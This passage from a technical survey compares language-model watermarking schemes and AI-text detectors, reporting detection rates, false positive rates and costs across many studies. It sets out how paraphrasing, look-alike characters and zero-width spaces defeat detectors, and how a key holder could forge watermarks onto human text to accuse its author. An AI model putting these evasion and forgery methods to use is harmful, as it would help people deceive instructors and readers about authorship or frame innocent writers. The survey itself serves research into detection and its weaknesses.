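The letters-only version ignores such characters. Its score was unchanged on all 128 texts, and its AUC stayed at 0.773. Because the score depends only on letters, someone could change "$50 million" to "$90 million" without affecting it, and the version is unsuitable for code or mathematics.

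Li set detection thresholds using human text, a mix of film reviews and Wikipedia articles in English, French and Chinese. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of this text, two earlier versions of the detector found none of 128 watermarked texts, even without edits.

The false positive rate also depended on the source of the text. Li set a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% on three of the four sources and applied it to the fourth. In the worst case, the default detector flagged 8.8% of the human documents. The false positive rate was 2.0% on human texts in which one 128-character passage appeared eight times.

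The one-byte context is a likely cause. With a given key, "h" after "t" is either always green or always red, and the pair occurs throughout English. If the common pairs of one language happen to be mostly green, all its texts score high. For example, a human-written article with 3,000 scored bytes gets a z-score of 3.3 if 53% of them are green instead of the expected 50%.

Counting each pair only once reduced the worst rate for an unfamiliar source from 8.8% to 0.48%, and the rate for repeated passages from 2.0% to 0.02%. Li reports no detection rate for this version, but it is probably lower, because a one-byte context leaves far fewer distinct pairs than there are bytes in the text.

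### Why one trial succeeded and the other didn't

Both designs score bytes, yet Wang and Li detected 99.5% of texts and Li found too little power for practical use. The trials differed in almost every setting:

| Setting | ByteMark | TI-WM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Base models with 1.4 to 3 billion parameters | Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, answering writing prompts |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, full vocabulary | Temperature 0.8, top 95% of probability |
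| Favoured tokens | Top quarter by mean byte score | Those with more than half their bytes green |
| Bias δ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Context | 8 bytes | 1 byte |
| Length | 200 tokens, no early stopping | Up to 200 tokens, average 190 to 195 |
| Repeated pairs | Counted once | Counted every time |
| Human texts for the threshold | Same dataset as the prompts | Four sources in three languages |

Calibration on mixed human text explains only part of the gap, because the signal was already weak in unedited text. Li measured the AUCs for unedited text against ordinary output from the same model, so differences between human sources don't affect them. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.754 corresponds to detecting about 9% of texts at an FPR of 1%, and 0.848 to about 19%.

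The byte rule isn't the main reason for that weakness. KGW, which scores tokens, had AUCs of 0.857 and 0.894 on the same models in Li's experiment, or detection rates of about 21% and 29% by the same conversion. EXP-edit, Kuditipudi and colleagues' key-sequence scheme, did no better than chance on unedited Qwen texts.

The type of model is a stronger candidate. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At 200 tokens and an FPR of 1%, it detected 39% of prose answers from each model. With Wang and Li's base models, the same scheme detected 100% at the same length and FPR. Instruction-tuned models tend to write more predictable text, as Alpaca did in Kuditipudi and colleagues' test. The two tests also differed in prompts and implementation, so this is good evidence but not a controlled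 comparison.

Detection also depends on the strength of the bias. A bias of 1.25 multiplies a favoured token's weight by 3.5, less than half the factor for a bias of 2. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests of KGW, lowering the bias (δ) from 2 to 1 reduced detection by about 22 percentage points. Li varied the bias from 0.5 to 2 and found that stronger settings restored much of the ranking after edits, but didn't measure detection at a threshold set on human text in those tests.

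Length affects detection but can't explain the difference between the two trials, since both used about 200 tokens. In Li's test, the number of Qwen texts above z = 4 rose from 10 of 128 at a limit of 100 tokens to 40 at 200 and 80 at 400. Wang and Li's character counts imply texts of only about 420 characters, which is surprisingly short for about 200 tokens. Preventing the models from ending their text may have helped ByteMark if they then continued with less predictable material, but nobody has tested this.

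Both papers tested the treatment of repeats, and it improved false-positive rates in both. Neither shows how much it changes the share of watermarked texts detected.

The effect of context length is still conjecture. In ByteMark's 50 sample texts, 98% of the byte positions had a distinct combination of context and byte, so common letter pairs can't shift the score of a whole language. This would explain why ByteMark's false-positive rates were steady across English, German and Chinese while TI-WM's were not. But Li compared only contexts of zero and one byte, and Wang and Li's main tests used eight. Wang and Li also cut their human texts to 400 characters. Full articles would be a harder test, because a shift in the share of green bytes is easier to detect in longer texts.

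A one-byte context limits the damage from an edit but gives common byte pairs a permanent colour. Lengthening the context to eight bytes avoids this, but the watermark then loses its advantage over KGW when letters change.

### One key for many companies

A byte-keyed rule makes it possible for different language models to share one detector. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) describes a hypothetical shared detector for every language model on the European market. ByteMark would make a shared detector possible by giving all participating companies the same key. Wang and Li acknowledge that a leak from any one company would expose every company's watermark.

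Detection can also leak the key. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) warns that with most current watermarks, anyone who has the detector also has the key and can mark new text with it. Wang and Li suggest running ByteMark's detector in a browser extension or a reviewing tool, where the verifier holds the key. This would be convenient for an instructor, but it's hard to reconcile with Wang and Li's requirement that the key stay secret.

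A forger with the key could make a human text look machine-written, for example to accuse its author of cheating. If all companies shared a key, none could show from the watermark alone that its own model hadn't written the text.

A detector that keeps its key on a server can still help forgers, depending on what it reveals. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tried to add watermarks to 1,000 human-written answers from an online forum. Their detectors had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of forgeries that succeeded.

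| What the forger could see | Gumbel, text reworded | Gumbel, 10% word edits | KGW, text reworded | KGW, 10% word edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| A score for every token | 20.8 | 56.3 | 78.6 | 1.3 |

Forgers gained almost nothing from a detection service that returned only a verdict, but detailed scores made forgery practical. Anyone with the key can compute those scores at will. These results are for token-keyed watermarks, and neither ByteMark nor TI-WM has been tested in a comparable way.

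Some forgers can learn a watermark's rule from a collection of watermarked text, without using a detector. Milis and colleagues found that such attacks forged most texts when the watermark used a context of two tokens, but at most 3% when it used three. ByteMark's eight-byte context spans only about one and a half average tokens, which suggests that its rule may be learnable too. Sharing the key across models would make this easier, because forgers could learn the same rule from the output of every participating model.

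TI-WM's one-byte context is even easier to learn. Li used watermarked text to estimate which bytes were green, then forged the watermark on human text by changing the case of letters. Converting all letters to lower case before scoring defeats this attack, but Li doesn't claim it would stop a forger who adapts.

Companies could use ByteMark's public rule with separate keys. A leak would then affect only one company, and a positive result would identify the key involved. The detector would have to try every key, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the total FPR the same. For texts like Wang and Li's 50 examples (median z of 4.81, standard deviation 1), and a total FPR of 1%, using ten keys instead of one would reduce detection from about 99% to 96%. Detection would fall to about 82% with 190 keys, which is roughly the number of organisations that have signed the European code of practice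 on AI-generated content, according to Nemecek and colleagues. A document written by several companies' models would also again contain segments that have to be detected separately, although the detector could read each segment without knowing its tokenizer.

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. The model uses a public key for about half of its tokens, chosen at random, and a private key for the rest. A forger who can see only the public scores raises those but not the private ones, so the provider can test for an imbalance between the two. This caught many forgeries, but 45% passed both tests when forgers could see public token scores, edited up to 20% of the words and stopped before the imbalance became obvious.

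The public detector also has less evidence. If ByteMark were split this way, a text with a z of 4.81 would score about 2.4 on the public key, and only about half of such texts would be detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes that the provider choose one of several secret keys for each output. A genuine text should match exactly one key, so a text that matches several needs review. The method makes forgery harder, but the provider must protect all the keys and test every text against current and retired ones.

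Public-key cryptography would remove the need to share a secret. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) embeds a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the provider can create. Its detector has to find a complete message and signature in the text, so an unbroken stretch must survive editing. *DHMark* (2026) uses a more statistical method. The provider keeps a secret sampling key, and anyone can check whether the text's labels agree with an authorised message more often than expected by chance. But it assigns labels to tokens, so a public verifier would presumably still need the right tokenizer.

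## Trials of watermarks keyed to meaning

Rewording a sentence changes many of its tokens and bytes but keeps its meaning. Several designs therefore base the watermark on an embedding, a list of numbers (often 768) that represents a text's meaning. A separate neural network called an encoder computes the embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

These watermarks work in one of two ways. Some use the embedding of the preceding text to determine which tokens the model should favour. Others have the model write several candidates for each sentence and keep one whose embedding meets a secret condition.

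### Meaning as context, tokens as signal

Liu and colleagues introduced SIR in 2024. SIR and X-SIR, a version for translated text, belong to the first family. Before each token, SIR embeds the text so far instead of hashing the previous tokens as KGW does. A small trained network then turns the embedding into a bias for every token in the vocabulary. Unlike the hash, the embedding should barely change when one token changes, so the tokens after an edit should keep nearly the same biases.

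The biases still belong to token numbers, which is why SIR failed along with KGW when Wang and Li replaced the detector's tokenizer.

Even with the right tokenizer, a context based on meaning helped less than one would expect. Liang and colleagues made several changes that preserve meaning and measured detection at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%:

| Change to the text | SIR | KGW |
| --- | --- | --- |
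| None | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Contractions introduced ("do not" to "don't") | 58.0% | 94.4% |
| Contractions expanded | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| Synonyms | 44.0% | 88.7% |
| DIPPER paraphrase, 20% setting | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| DIPPER paraphrase, 40% setting | 30.0% | 48.5% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that SIR's network can't predict the biases accurately enough once the text has changed. SIR did better than KGW in other tests. In *PMark*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite web text from OPT-1.3B and detected 74.2% of SIR texts, compared with 51.4% of KGW texts.

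### SemStamp, step by step

The second family starts with Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*. Their scheme cuts the space of embeddings with three random planes. An embedding lies on one side or the other of each plane, which gives three bits and therefore eight regions, from 000 to 111. To write a sentence, the model and the watermarking code go through these steps:

1. The encoder embeds the previous sentence. Suppose it falls in region 101.
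2. A random number generator, seeded with that region and a secret number, picks two of the eight regions as valid. Suppose they are 010 and 110.
3. The model writes a candidate sentence. Its positions relative to the three planes are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.08, where the sign gives the side and a value near zero means that the sentence is close to the plane. It falls in region 101, which isn't valid, so the code discards it.
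4. The next candidate has −0.15, 0.22 and −0.01. Region 010 is valid, but the third value is within a safety margin of 0.02, so a slight rewording could move the sentence across the plane. The code discards this one too.
5. The third candidate has 0.09, 0.17 and −0.20. It falls in region 110, outside the margin, and becomes the next sentence.

If a paraphrase moves the kept sentence to 0.06, 0.19 and −0.15, the sentence stays in region 110. It still counts as valid, and the valid regions for the next sentence don't change.

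The detector splits the text into sentences, embeds them, rebuilds the valid regions and counts the sentences that fall in them. It then computes the same z-score as KGW, with sentences in place of tokens and γ = 0.25. A 200-token text has about a dozen sentences. If it has 12, an average of three would fall in valid regions by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A text needs nine valid sentences to reach z = 4, and one with all 12 valid has z = 6.

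With so few units, each sentence has a large effect on the score. The valid regions for a sentence depend on the one before it, so moving one sentence into another region disturbs two checks, its own and the next sentence's, just as replacing a token does in KGW with h = 1. If the disturbed checks pass at the chance rate, the expected score falls from 6 to 5.

Predictable text is as much of a problem for watermarks keyed to meaning as for token-keyed ones. If the model writes almost the same sentence every time, all the candidates fall in the same region. SemStamp stops after a fixed number of attempts and keeps the last candidate, even if it is invalid.

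SemStamp has the advantage of not interfering with the choice of individual tokens. Hou and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.20 with SemStamp, 10.02 without a watermark and 12.17 with KGW.

### Later schemes

Random planes can split a group of similar sentences between regions. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the planes with clusters learned from text in the relevant domain, so sentences on the same topic tend to share a region. *SimMark* (2025) uses the similarity between consecutive sentences as the signal.

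PMark, Huo and colleagues' scheme, uses four secret directions in the embedding space. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence. For the first direction, the code finds the median position of the candidates and keeps the 32 on the side chosen by a secret bit. It repeats this with the other three directions, which leaves 16, 8 and then 4 candidates, and picks one of the four at random. Each sentence carries four bits of evidence instead of one, and averaged over all keys, the model's distribution of sentences stays the same.

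PMark's detector has to generate new candidates with the original model to find the medians again, which is a stronger requirement than having the model's tokenizer. A second version, offline PMark, assumes every median is zero, so it doesn't need the model.

PMark uses new secret bits for each sentence position. If a paraphraser splits the second sentence in two, every later sentence moves one place and the detector compares it with the wrong bits. *SAMark* (2026) criticises earlier schemes for this dependence on sentence order. Its scheme uses the same bits for every sentence in a response, and its detector infers them by majority vote over the text. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, point out that, as a result, any text whose sentences lean to one side scores high, whether or not it has a watermark. SAMark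 therefore sets its threshold using human text.

### AliMark

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a different pattern for each sentence but lets the detector realign the text. The idea of realignment comes from Kuditipudi and colleagues' key-sequence scheme, which aligns tokens with a secret sequence.

AliMark's key includes eight secret directions and a long random sequence of bits divided into blocks of eight. The first sentence should match the first block, the second sentence the second block, and so on. To read a sentence's bits, the code embeds the sentence and checks which side of each direction the embedding falls on. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the code keeps one with the most matching bits.

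If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, a candidate has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight, so a set of 64 candidates contains a perfect match only 22% of the time. It contains a candidate with at least seven matching bits 90% of the time. The typical sentence in an AliMark text should therefore have one wrong bit before anyone edits it.

Detection has three stages:

1. The detector makes variants of the text. It merges each pair of neighbouring sentences in turn and splits each sentence in turn at its midpoint. With the original, a 12-sentence text gives 24 variants.
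2. It aligns each variant with stretches of the secret sequence of different lengths. Comparing a sentence with a block costs one point for every bit that differs. Skipping a sentence or a block costs eight points.
3. It divides the lowest total cost by the length of the longer sequence and computes how far the result lies below the average for random bits, in standard deviations. The highest score from all the attempts is the score of the text.

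If a paraphraser splits the fourth of 12 sentences in two, a detector that compares position by position would check nine sentences against the wrong blocks. Each would have about four wrong bits, or about 36 in total. AliMark's alignment can skip one half of the split sentence for a penalty of eight points, so that the later sentences line up again. The variant that merges the two halves might avoid that penalty.

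Taking the highest of many scores calls for a stricter threshold, which Li and colleagues' detection rates at fixed FPRs already take into account.

### Detection after paraphrasing

Three of these studies used the same two paraphrasing models to test text from OPT-1.3B on BookSum, a collection of book passages and summaries. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts detected at an FPR of 1%.

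| Watermark and paraphraser | Hou and colleagues (2023) | Huo and colleagues (2025) | Li and colleagues (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW, Pegasus | 89.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| SemStamp, Pegasus | 90.1 | 89.0 | 65.8 |
| PMark, Pegasus | – | 97.4 | 82.6 |
| AliMark, Pegasus | – | – | 93.8 |
| KGW, GPT-3.5 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SemStamp, GPT-3.5 | 55.0 | 79.6 | 17.0 |
| PMark, GPT-3.5 | – | 95.4 | 29.2 |
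| AliMark, GPT-3.5 | – | – | 60.2 |

In each study, the researchers who ran the test also developed the newest scheme, which performed best. Sentence-level schemes still rank above KGW fairly consistently within each column, but the figures vary enormously.

The studies paraphrased with GPT-3.5 in different ways, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Hou and colleagues had it rewrite one sentence at a time, which preserves the order of the sentences and mostly preserves their number. Huo and colleagues also describe their paraphrasing as a sentence-level attack. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the whole text, and most of the rewrites had a different number of sentences from the original. PMark's bits depend on sentence position, so a change in the number of sentences should weaken it badly. Its rate in Li and colleagues' study is less than a third of the rate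 its designers report.

The same explanation doesn't work for KGW, which doesn't use sentences. Huo and colleagues detected 1.4% of KGW texts on BookSum after Pegasus paraphrasing but 89.3% on C4, while Li and colleagues detected 1% on both datasets. The settings of the KGW baselines must differ in some important way, and the reliability of comparisons between sentence-level and token-level schemes depends on those baselines.

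All three papers leave Unigram, a natural competitor, out of their main comparisons. Hou and colleagues found it strongly robust to paraphrasing in preliminary tests but excluded it because an outsider can learn its list. Liang and colleagues detected 97.6% and 87.7% of Unigram texts at the two DIPPER settings above, but Zhang and colleagues found that most Unigram texts from LLaMA went undetected after DIPPER paraphrasing.

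AliMark's lead is largest where the sentence structure changes. On BookSum, Li and colleagues detected 55.8% of AliMark texts, 26.6% of PMark texts and 20.3% of SemStamp texts after paraphrasing with DIPPER, which also rewrites whole passages. AliMark's lead over PMark after DIPPER was smaller on C4 (37.0% to 28.6%), where PMark did better than AliMark after the two paraphrasers that work sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each of AliMark's variants contains only one merge or split, so the detector can't undo several at once.

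Paraphrasers such as DIPPER aren't trying to defeat a particular watermark. Diaa and colleagues tested an adversary who knows how sentence-level schemes work, but has neither the key nor access to the detector, and rewrites the whole text with public models. They counted a success only if the text escaped detection at a false positive rate of 5% and kept at least 90% of its content by their measure. The adversary succeeded on between 32.6% and 47.9% of documents watermarked with SemStamp, k-SemStamp, PMark and SAMark. DIPPER had succeeded on only 18.7% of SAMark documents.

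Diaa and colleagues then modified k-SemStamp to use the same valid regions for every sentence, pick the candidate furthest inside a valid region, and divide the text by changes in meaning instead of punctuation. The most successful attack without access to the detector was adapted to this design and worked on 10.8% of documents. An adversary with the detector and its key still succeeded on 39.7%, compared with 65.5% for the original k-SemStamp. The changes lowered the quality score of the watermarked text by 4.4 percentage points.

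### Character edits and lost full stops

A sentence-level detector doesn't use the language model's tokenizer, but its encoder has its own. If a typing error breaks "language" into several pieces, the encoder computes a somewhat different embedding from those pieces. One error in a 17-word sentence should usually leave the sentence in the same region, especially with a safety margin, but errors in half the words might move it to a different one.

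Published measurements of how tokenization changes affect watermarks keyed to meaning are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues tested character edits only on token-keyed schemes. The closest evidence for sentence-level schemes comes from Huo and colleagues, who edited whole words in text from Mistral-7B. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 98.2% of PMark texts after deleting 15% of the words and 99.0% after replacing 15% with synonyms. The version of PMark that doesn't need the model reached 95.2% and 98.6%. Earlier sentence-level schemes did worse, which Huo and colleagues attribute to those schemes having only one piece of evidence per sentence.

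Word edits are an imperfect substitute for character edits. Deleting a word removes some meaning but leaves normal English, whereas a misspelled word keeps its meaning for a human reader but may split into pieces the encoder has seldom seen together. SIR, which also relies on an encoder, gives some reason for concern, because lowercasing hurt it far more than KGW in Liang and colleagues' benchmark. But SIR also loses evidence when tokens change, so this result doesn't show how a purely sentence-level scheme would do.

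Punctuation is a more obvious weakness. If someone accidentally deletes the full stop between two sentences in the middle of the 12-sentence SemStamp text, the detector counts 11 sentences. The merged sentence has a new embedding, and the sentence after it has a new set of valid regions, so only nine of the original checks remain intact. The expected score falls from 6 to 4.7. The same deletion would lower the score of the 200-token KGW example from 7.07 to 7.02.

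Headings, bullet points, abbreviations such as "Dr." and line breaks added by a website could have the same effect if the detector's sentence splitter treats them differently from the one used during generation. AliMark's detector can realign after such a change. With SAMark's fixed bits, the change affects only the sentences involved. Diaa and colleagues' division by meaning is meant to reduce the damage further.

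### Replacing the encoder

Wang and Li repeated their replacement experiment with sentence-level schemes, this time changing the encoder. The text came from C4 prompts, and the FPR was again 1%. The last column gives the highest rate reached with any wrong encoder.

| Scheme | Right encoder | Wrong encoders, average | Best wrong encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimMark | 91.8% | 9.2% | 30.1% |
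| SemStamp | 99.1% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| k-SemStamp | 96.6% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| AliMark | 99.8% | 6.5% | 18.8% |

Two encoders can both score a pair of sentences as similar and still place the pair in different parts of their embedding spaces, so a plane or secret direction chosen for one space has no particular meaning in the other. Some replacement encoders don't work at all. For example, one of the smaller encoders produces embeddings of 384 numbers, but AliMark's secret directions have 768.

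Replacing the encoder left more signal than replacing the tokenizer did in Wang and Li's tests, mainly when the two encoders were related. SimMark's 30.1% came from a smaller encoder in the same family, with an AUC of 0.905. AliMark's 18.8% came from SemStamp's encoder, which Hou and colleagues made by further training an earlier release of AliMark's encoder. A detector with a closely related encoder could therefore often rank watermarked text above human text, but it would miss most watermarked text at a strict threshold.

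Several companies could use the same encoder, because it is separate from the language model. Switching to a shared tokenizer would be harder, because each model learned to write in its own tokenizer's tokens. Wang and Li changed the language model to Pythia-1.4B and kept each scheme's encoder and settings. On C4, detection stayed at 99.4% for AliMark, 95% for SemStamp and 91.3% for k-SemStamp. It fell to 62.1% for SimMark, whose settings apparently suited the original model better.

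A shared encoder would have to remain in use for as long as anyone wanted to check old text. Wang and Li note that a provider who switches to a better encoder risks losing the watermarks in everything published before the switch, while one who keeps the old encoder has to maintain ageing software. Sharing the encoder also weakens security, since SemStamp assumes that it is private, and Diaa and colleagues treat it as part of the key. A byte-keyed rule requires agreement only on a key and a published specification, not on a neural network.

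### The cost of discarded sentences

Sentence-level schemes generate far more text than they keep. Wang and Li measured this with OpenLLaMA-3B on 50 prompts, and Huo and colleagues with OPT-1.3B on BookSum.

| Scheme | Tokens written per token kept, Wang and Li | Share of normal speed, Wang and Li | Tokens written per token kept, Huo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemStamp | 35.4 | 2.7% | 99.3 |
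| k-SemStamp | 10.1 | 9.7% | 13.3 |
| SimMark | 119.4 | 0.8% | 8.1 |
| AliMark | 100.7 | 28.6% | – |
| PMark | – | – | 16.0 |

At these speeds, a 200-token answer that normally takes three seconds would take about two minutes with SemStamp, nearly seven minutes with SimMark, and 11 seconds with AliMark. AliMark's figure isn't directly comparable because it ran on vLLM, faster software that generates many candidates in parallel, while the normal speed was measured on slower software. Parallel generation shortens the wait, but the provider still has to compute about 100 tokens for each one it delivers.

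The two studies' figures differ most for SimMark, by a factor of nearly 15. The amount of sampling these schemes need depends on how often a candidate meets the condition, which varies with the model, the prompts and the settings. Huo and colleagues compared schemes at equal detectability, and PMark's figure of 16 suggests that they used fewer candidates in that comparison than the 64 in their paraphrasing tests. Hou and colleagues reported that SemStamp generated 13.8 sentences for each one it kept. If the eight regions were equally likely, four would be enough without the safety margin, so the margin seems to account for most of the 13.8.

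Generating fewer candidates reduces AliMark's computation but also makes it less robust to paraphrasing. When Li and colleagues reduced the candidates from 64 to 8 on BookSum, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to 97.4% for unedited text, and from 61.6% to 25.4% after paraphrasing with DIPPER. With eight candidates, the best one typically matches six of the eight bits instead of seven, which leaves less room for the errors that a paraphrase adds.

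Detection is cheap by comparison. AliMark's detector took 0.34 seconds for a text of 128 sentences.

### Translation

Translation replaces every word and usually every token, so it removes almost all of a watermark keyed to tokens or bytes. X-SIR, which He and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to preserve the signal by giving words with the same meaning in different languages the same bias. If the key favours the token for "dog", it also favours "Hund" and "chien". Part of the watermark therefore survives translation, even if the translator doesn't know about it.

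This works only for words that are single tokens. A piece such as "aphr", from the middle of "paraphrase", has no meaning and therefore no counterpart in another language. Tokenizers have many whole-word tokens for English and other languages common in their training text, but far fewer for languages that are rare in it. In those languages, most words break into pieces that belong to no cluster, so the translated text carries little of the signal.

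STEAM, a 2025 method, changes the detector rather than the watermark. It translates the suspect text back into the language the model may have written it in, then scores the result as usual. It doesn't depend on clusters, so it can be used with any watermark, but the back-translation must recover enough of the original wording.

Liang and colleagues give an idea of how much does return. They translated watermarked English text into French and back with a public translation model, and scored the English result at an FPR of 1%:

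| Watermark | Unedited | After French and back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Gumbel | 99.6% | 66.7% |
| DIP | 97.8% | 57.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 23.2% |
| KGW | 99.3% | 22.2% |
| SIR | 97.8% | 0.0% |

They designed this as a test of removal, but a detector that translates a French version back into English would be scoring much the same text. Back-translation should therefore work well for Unigram, which depends only on recovering the right words, and poorly for KGW, which also depends on the words next to them. SIR's 0% is another sign that its context is less stable than it was designed to be. French is also one of the easier cases. Translating back from a language with weaker translation software would recover less of the original wording, and X-SIR's clusters often cover those same languages badly.

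A detector that doesn't know the original language would have to try several, with a stricter threshold, just as it would with unknown tokenizers.

Some encoders give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so a sentence-level watermark built on such an encoder might in principle be detectable in the translated text, without translating it back. Huo and colleagues tested only text that Llama-3.1-8B had translated into another language and back. PMark had the highest detection rates of the schemes they compared.

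## Detectors and records that use no watermark

Text can also show its origin without a watermark. A detector can measure how probable the wording is under a language model, a provider can search its past outputs, and a file can carry a signed record of where its contents came from. These methods depend on tokenization to very different degrees.

### Scoring text by its probability

Language models tend to write tokens to which other language models also assign high probability, whereas people make less predictable choices. The simplest detectors therefore compute a text's log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of its tokens' probabilities, and flag the text if this value is low.

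Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a passage with slightly rewritten versions of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) describes the method in three steps:

1. Perturb: a second model, T5, blanks out short stretches of the passage, about 15% of the words, and fills the gaps with its own wording. It does this many times.
2. Score: a language model computes the log-probability of the original x and of each rewrite x̃.
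3. Compare: the detector computes d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃).

Rewriting usually makes a model's own text less probable, so d is large. For human text, d is closer to zero. On news articles, DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97 across five models, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method. Fast-DetectGPT is much quicker because it compares each token with its alternatives at the same position instead of rewriting the text.

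A prompt can make a text improbable whether a person or a model writes it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of a story about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The paper's detector, Binoculars, uses two similar models to divide the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. It classifies text that scores below 0.901 as AI-generated. GPT-4's capybara story scored 0.73, although its perplexity was higher than that of typical human text.

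All of these detectors use the tokenizer of their own scoring model. They don't need the tokenizer of the model that wrote the text, so they avoid the wrong-tokenizer problem that defeats token-keyed watermarks, but character edits do affect them.

### One look-alike letter

In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2025) edited the opening of the capybara story, which contains the words "unlike any other". Replacing the "o" in " other" with a Greek omicron changes it from one token to three: the space with the omicron's first byte, the omicron's second byte, and "ther".

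Suppose a model gives " other" a probability of 90% after "unlike any". The word then adds 0.1 to the total surprise. If the three pieces have probabilities of 0.01%, 20% and 50%, they add 9.2, 1.6 and 0.7, or 11.5 in all. In a 100-token text with a log-perplexity of 2.00, this one letter raises the log-perplexity to 2.07, and five such words raise it to 2.34.

A damaged position gives strong evidence of a human author in a perplexity-based detector, whereas it gives no evidence either way in a watermark detector. One edit can therefore outweigh many intact tokens. Dividing by the cross-perplexity doesn't cancel this effect. For example, if both models predict " other" and an unusual token appears instead, the numerator rises sharply at that position but the denominator doesn't, because the models' predictions there are unchanged.

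### Seven detectors in SilverSpeak

Creo and Pudasaini tested six detectors on academic abstracts, student essays, Reuters news and creative writing. They tested a seventh, which detects a KGW watermark with h = 1, on 200-token news texts from OPT-1.3B. Each dataset had 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts. They replaced characters with look-alikes, either a random 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters or every character that has a look-alike.

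The table gives each detector's accuracy as a Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over that detector's datasets. The coefficient is 1 if every label is right and 0 if the labels are no better than chance.

| Detector | Unedited | 5% replaced | 20% replaced | Usual label for heavily edited text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.01 | Human |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.00 | Human |
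| DetectGPT | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.08 | AI |
| Ghostbuster | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.05 | AI |
| ArguGPT | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Human |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.06 | Human |
| Watermark | 0.92 | 0.18 | −0.03 | Human |

Across all the tests, replacing 5% of characters lowered the average coefficient from 0.64 to 0.17, and replacing every character that could be replaced lowered it to −0.01. If the watermark detector flagged no human texts, its coefficients of 0.92 and 0.18 correspond to detection rates of about 92% and 6%.

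If tokens average 5.18 characters, as Zhang and colleagues found, replacing 5% of characters at random changes about 23% of tokens, and replacing 10% changes about 42%. The results for these character edits therefore aren't comparable with those from experiments that edit 5% or 10% of tokens.

ArguGPT and OpenAI's classifier are versions of the language model RoBERTa that were trained on examples to tell human from AI text, and they don't compute probabilities. Creo and Pudasaini found that unedited human and AI texts formed two separate clusters in ArguGPT's internal representations. Edited texts formed a third, in which human and AI texts were mixed.

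DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, which combines token probabilities from several weaker models, classified more texts as human at low replacement rates but nearly all texts as AI at high rates. Creo and Pudasaini's main explanation, that rare tokens raise perplexity, accounts for the texts wrongly classified as human but not for the switch to AI at high rates.

### The RAID baseline

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on a much larger collection, with each threshold set to flag 5% of unedited human text. The table lists eight of the detectors and the percentage of AI texts each one detected.

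| Detector | Unedited | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces | Misspellings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 99.1 | 78.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6 | 51.4 | 98.9 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 39.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT text | 44.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 82.2 | 69.5 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 78.6 |
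| Winston | 71.0 | 26.3 | 25.0 | 67.5 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

The look-alike test replaced every character on a fixed list, and the zero-width test put an invisible space around every visible character. The misspellings were much milder, changing about 1% of words in Shill and Nandi's sample of the same data, so the small losses are weak evidence about text with many typing errors. On Shill and Nandi's other collection, DetectRL, character-level edits lowered Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 25%.

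GPTZero, a commercial service, detected 66.2% of texts whether the edit was look-alike characters, zero-width spaces, extra ordinary spaces or added paragraph breaks, most likely because it cleans the text before scoring it. Dugan and colleagues queried the commercial services in January 2024, and other services may have added cleaning since.

### When the edited text is human

A detector that flags 99% of texts with zero-width spaces may simply be flagging anything that contains them. Shill and Nandi, who edited human text as well, set each threshold to flag 1% of unedited human documents. These are the percentages flagged:

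| Detector | AI, unedited | AI, look-alikes | Human, look-alikes | AI, zero-width | Human, zero-width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 74 | 16 | 0 | 80 | 62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38 | 61 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Lastde | 41 | 69 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
| Average log-probability | 21 | 11 | 0 | 95 | 98 |
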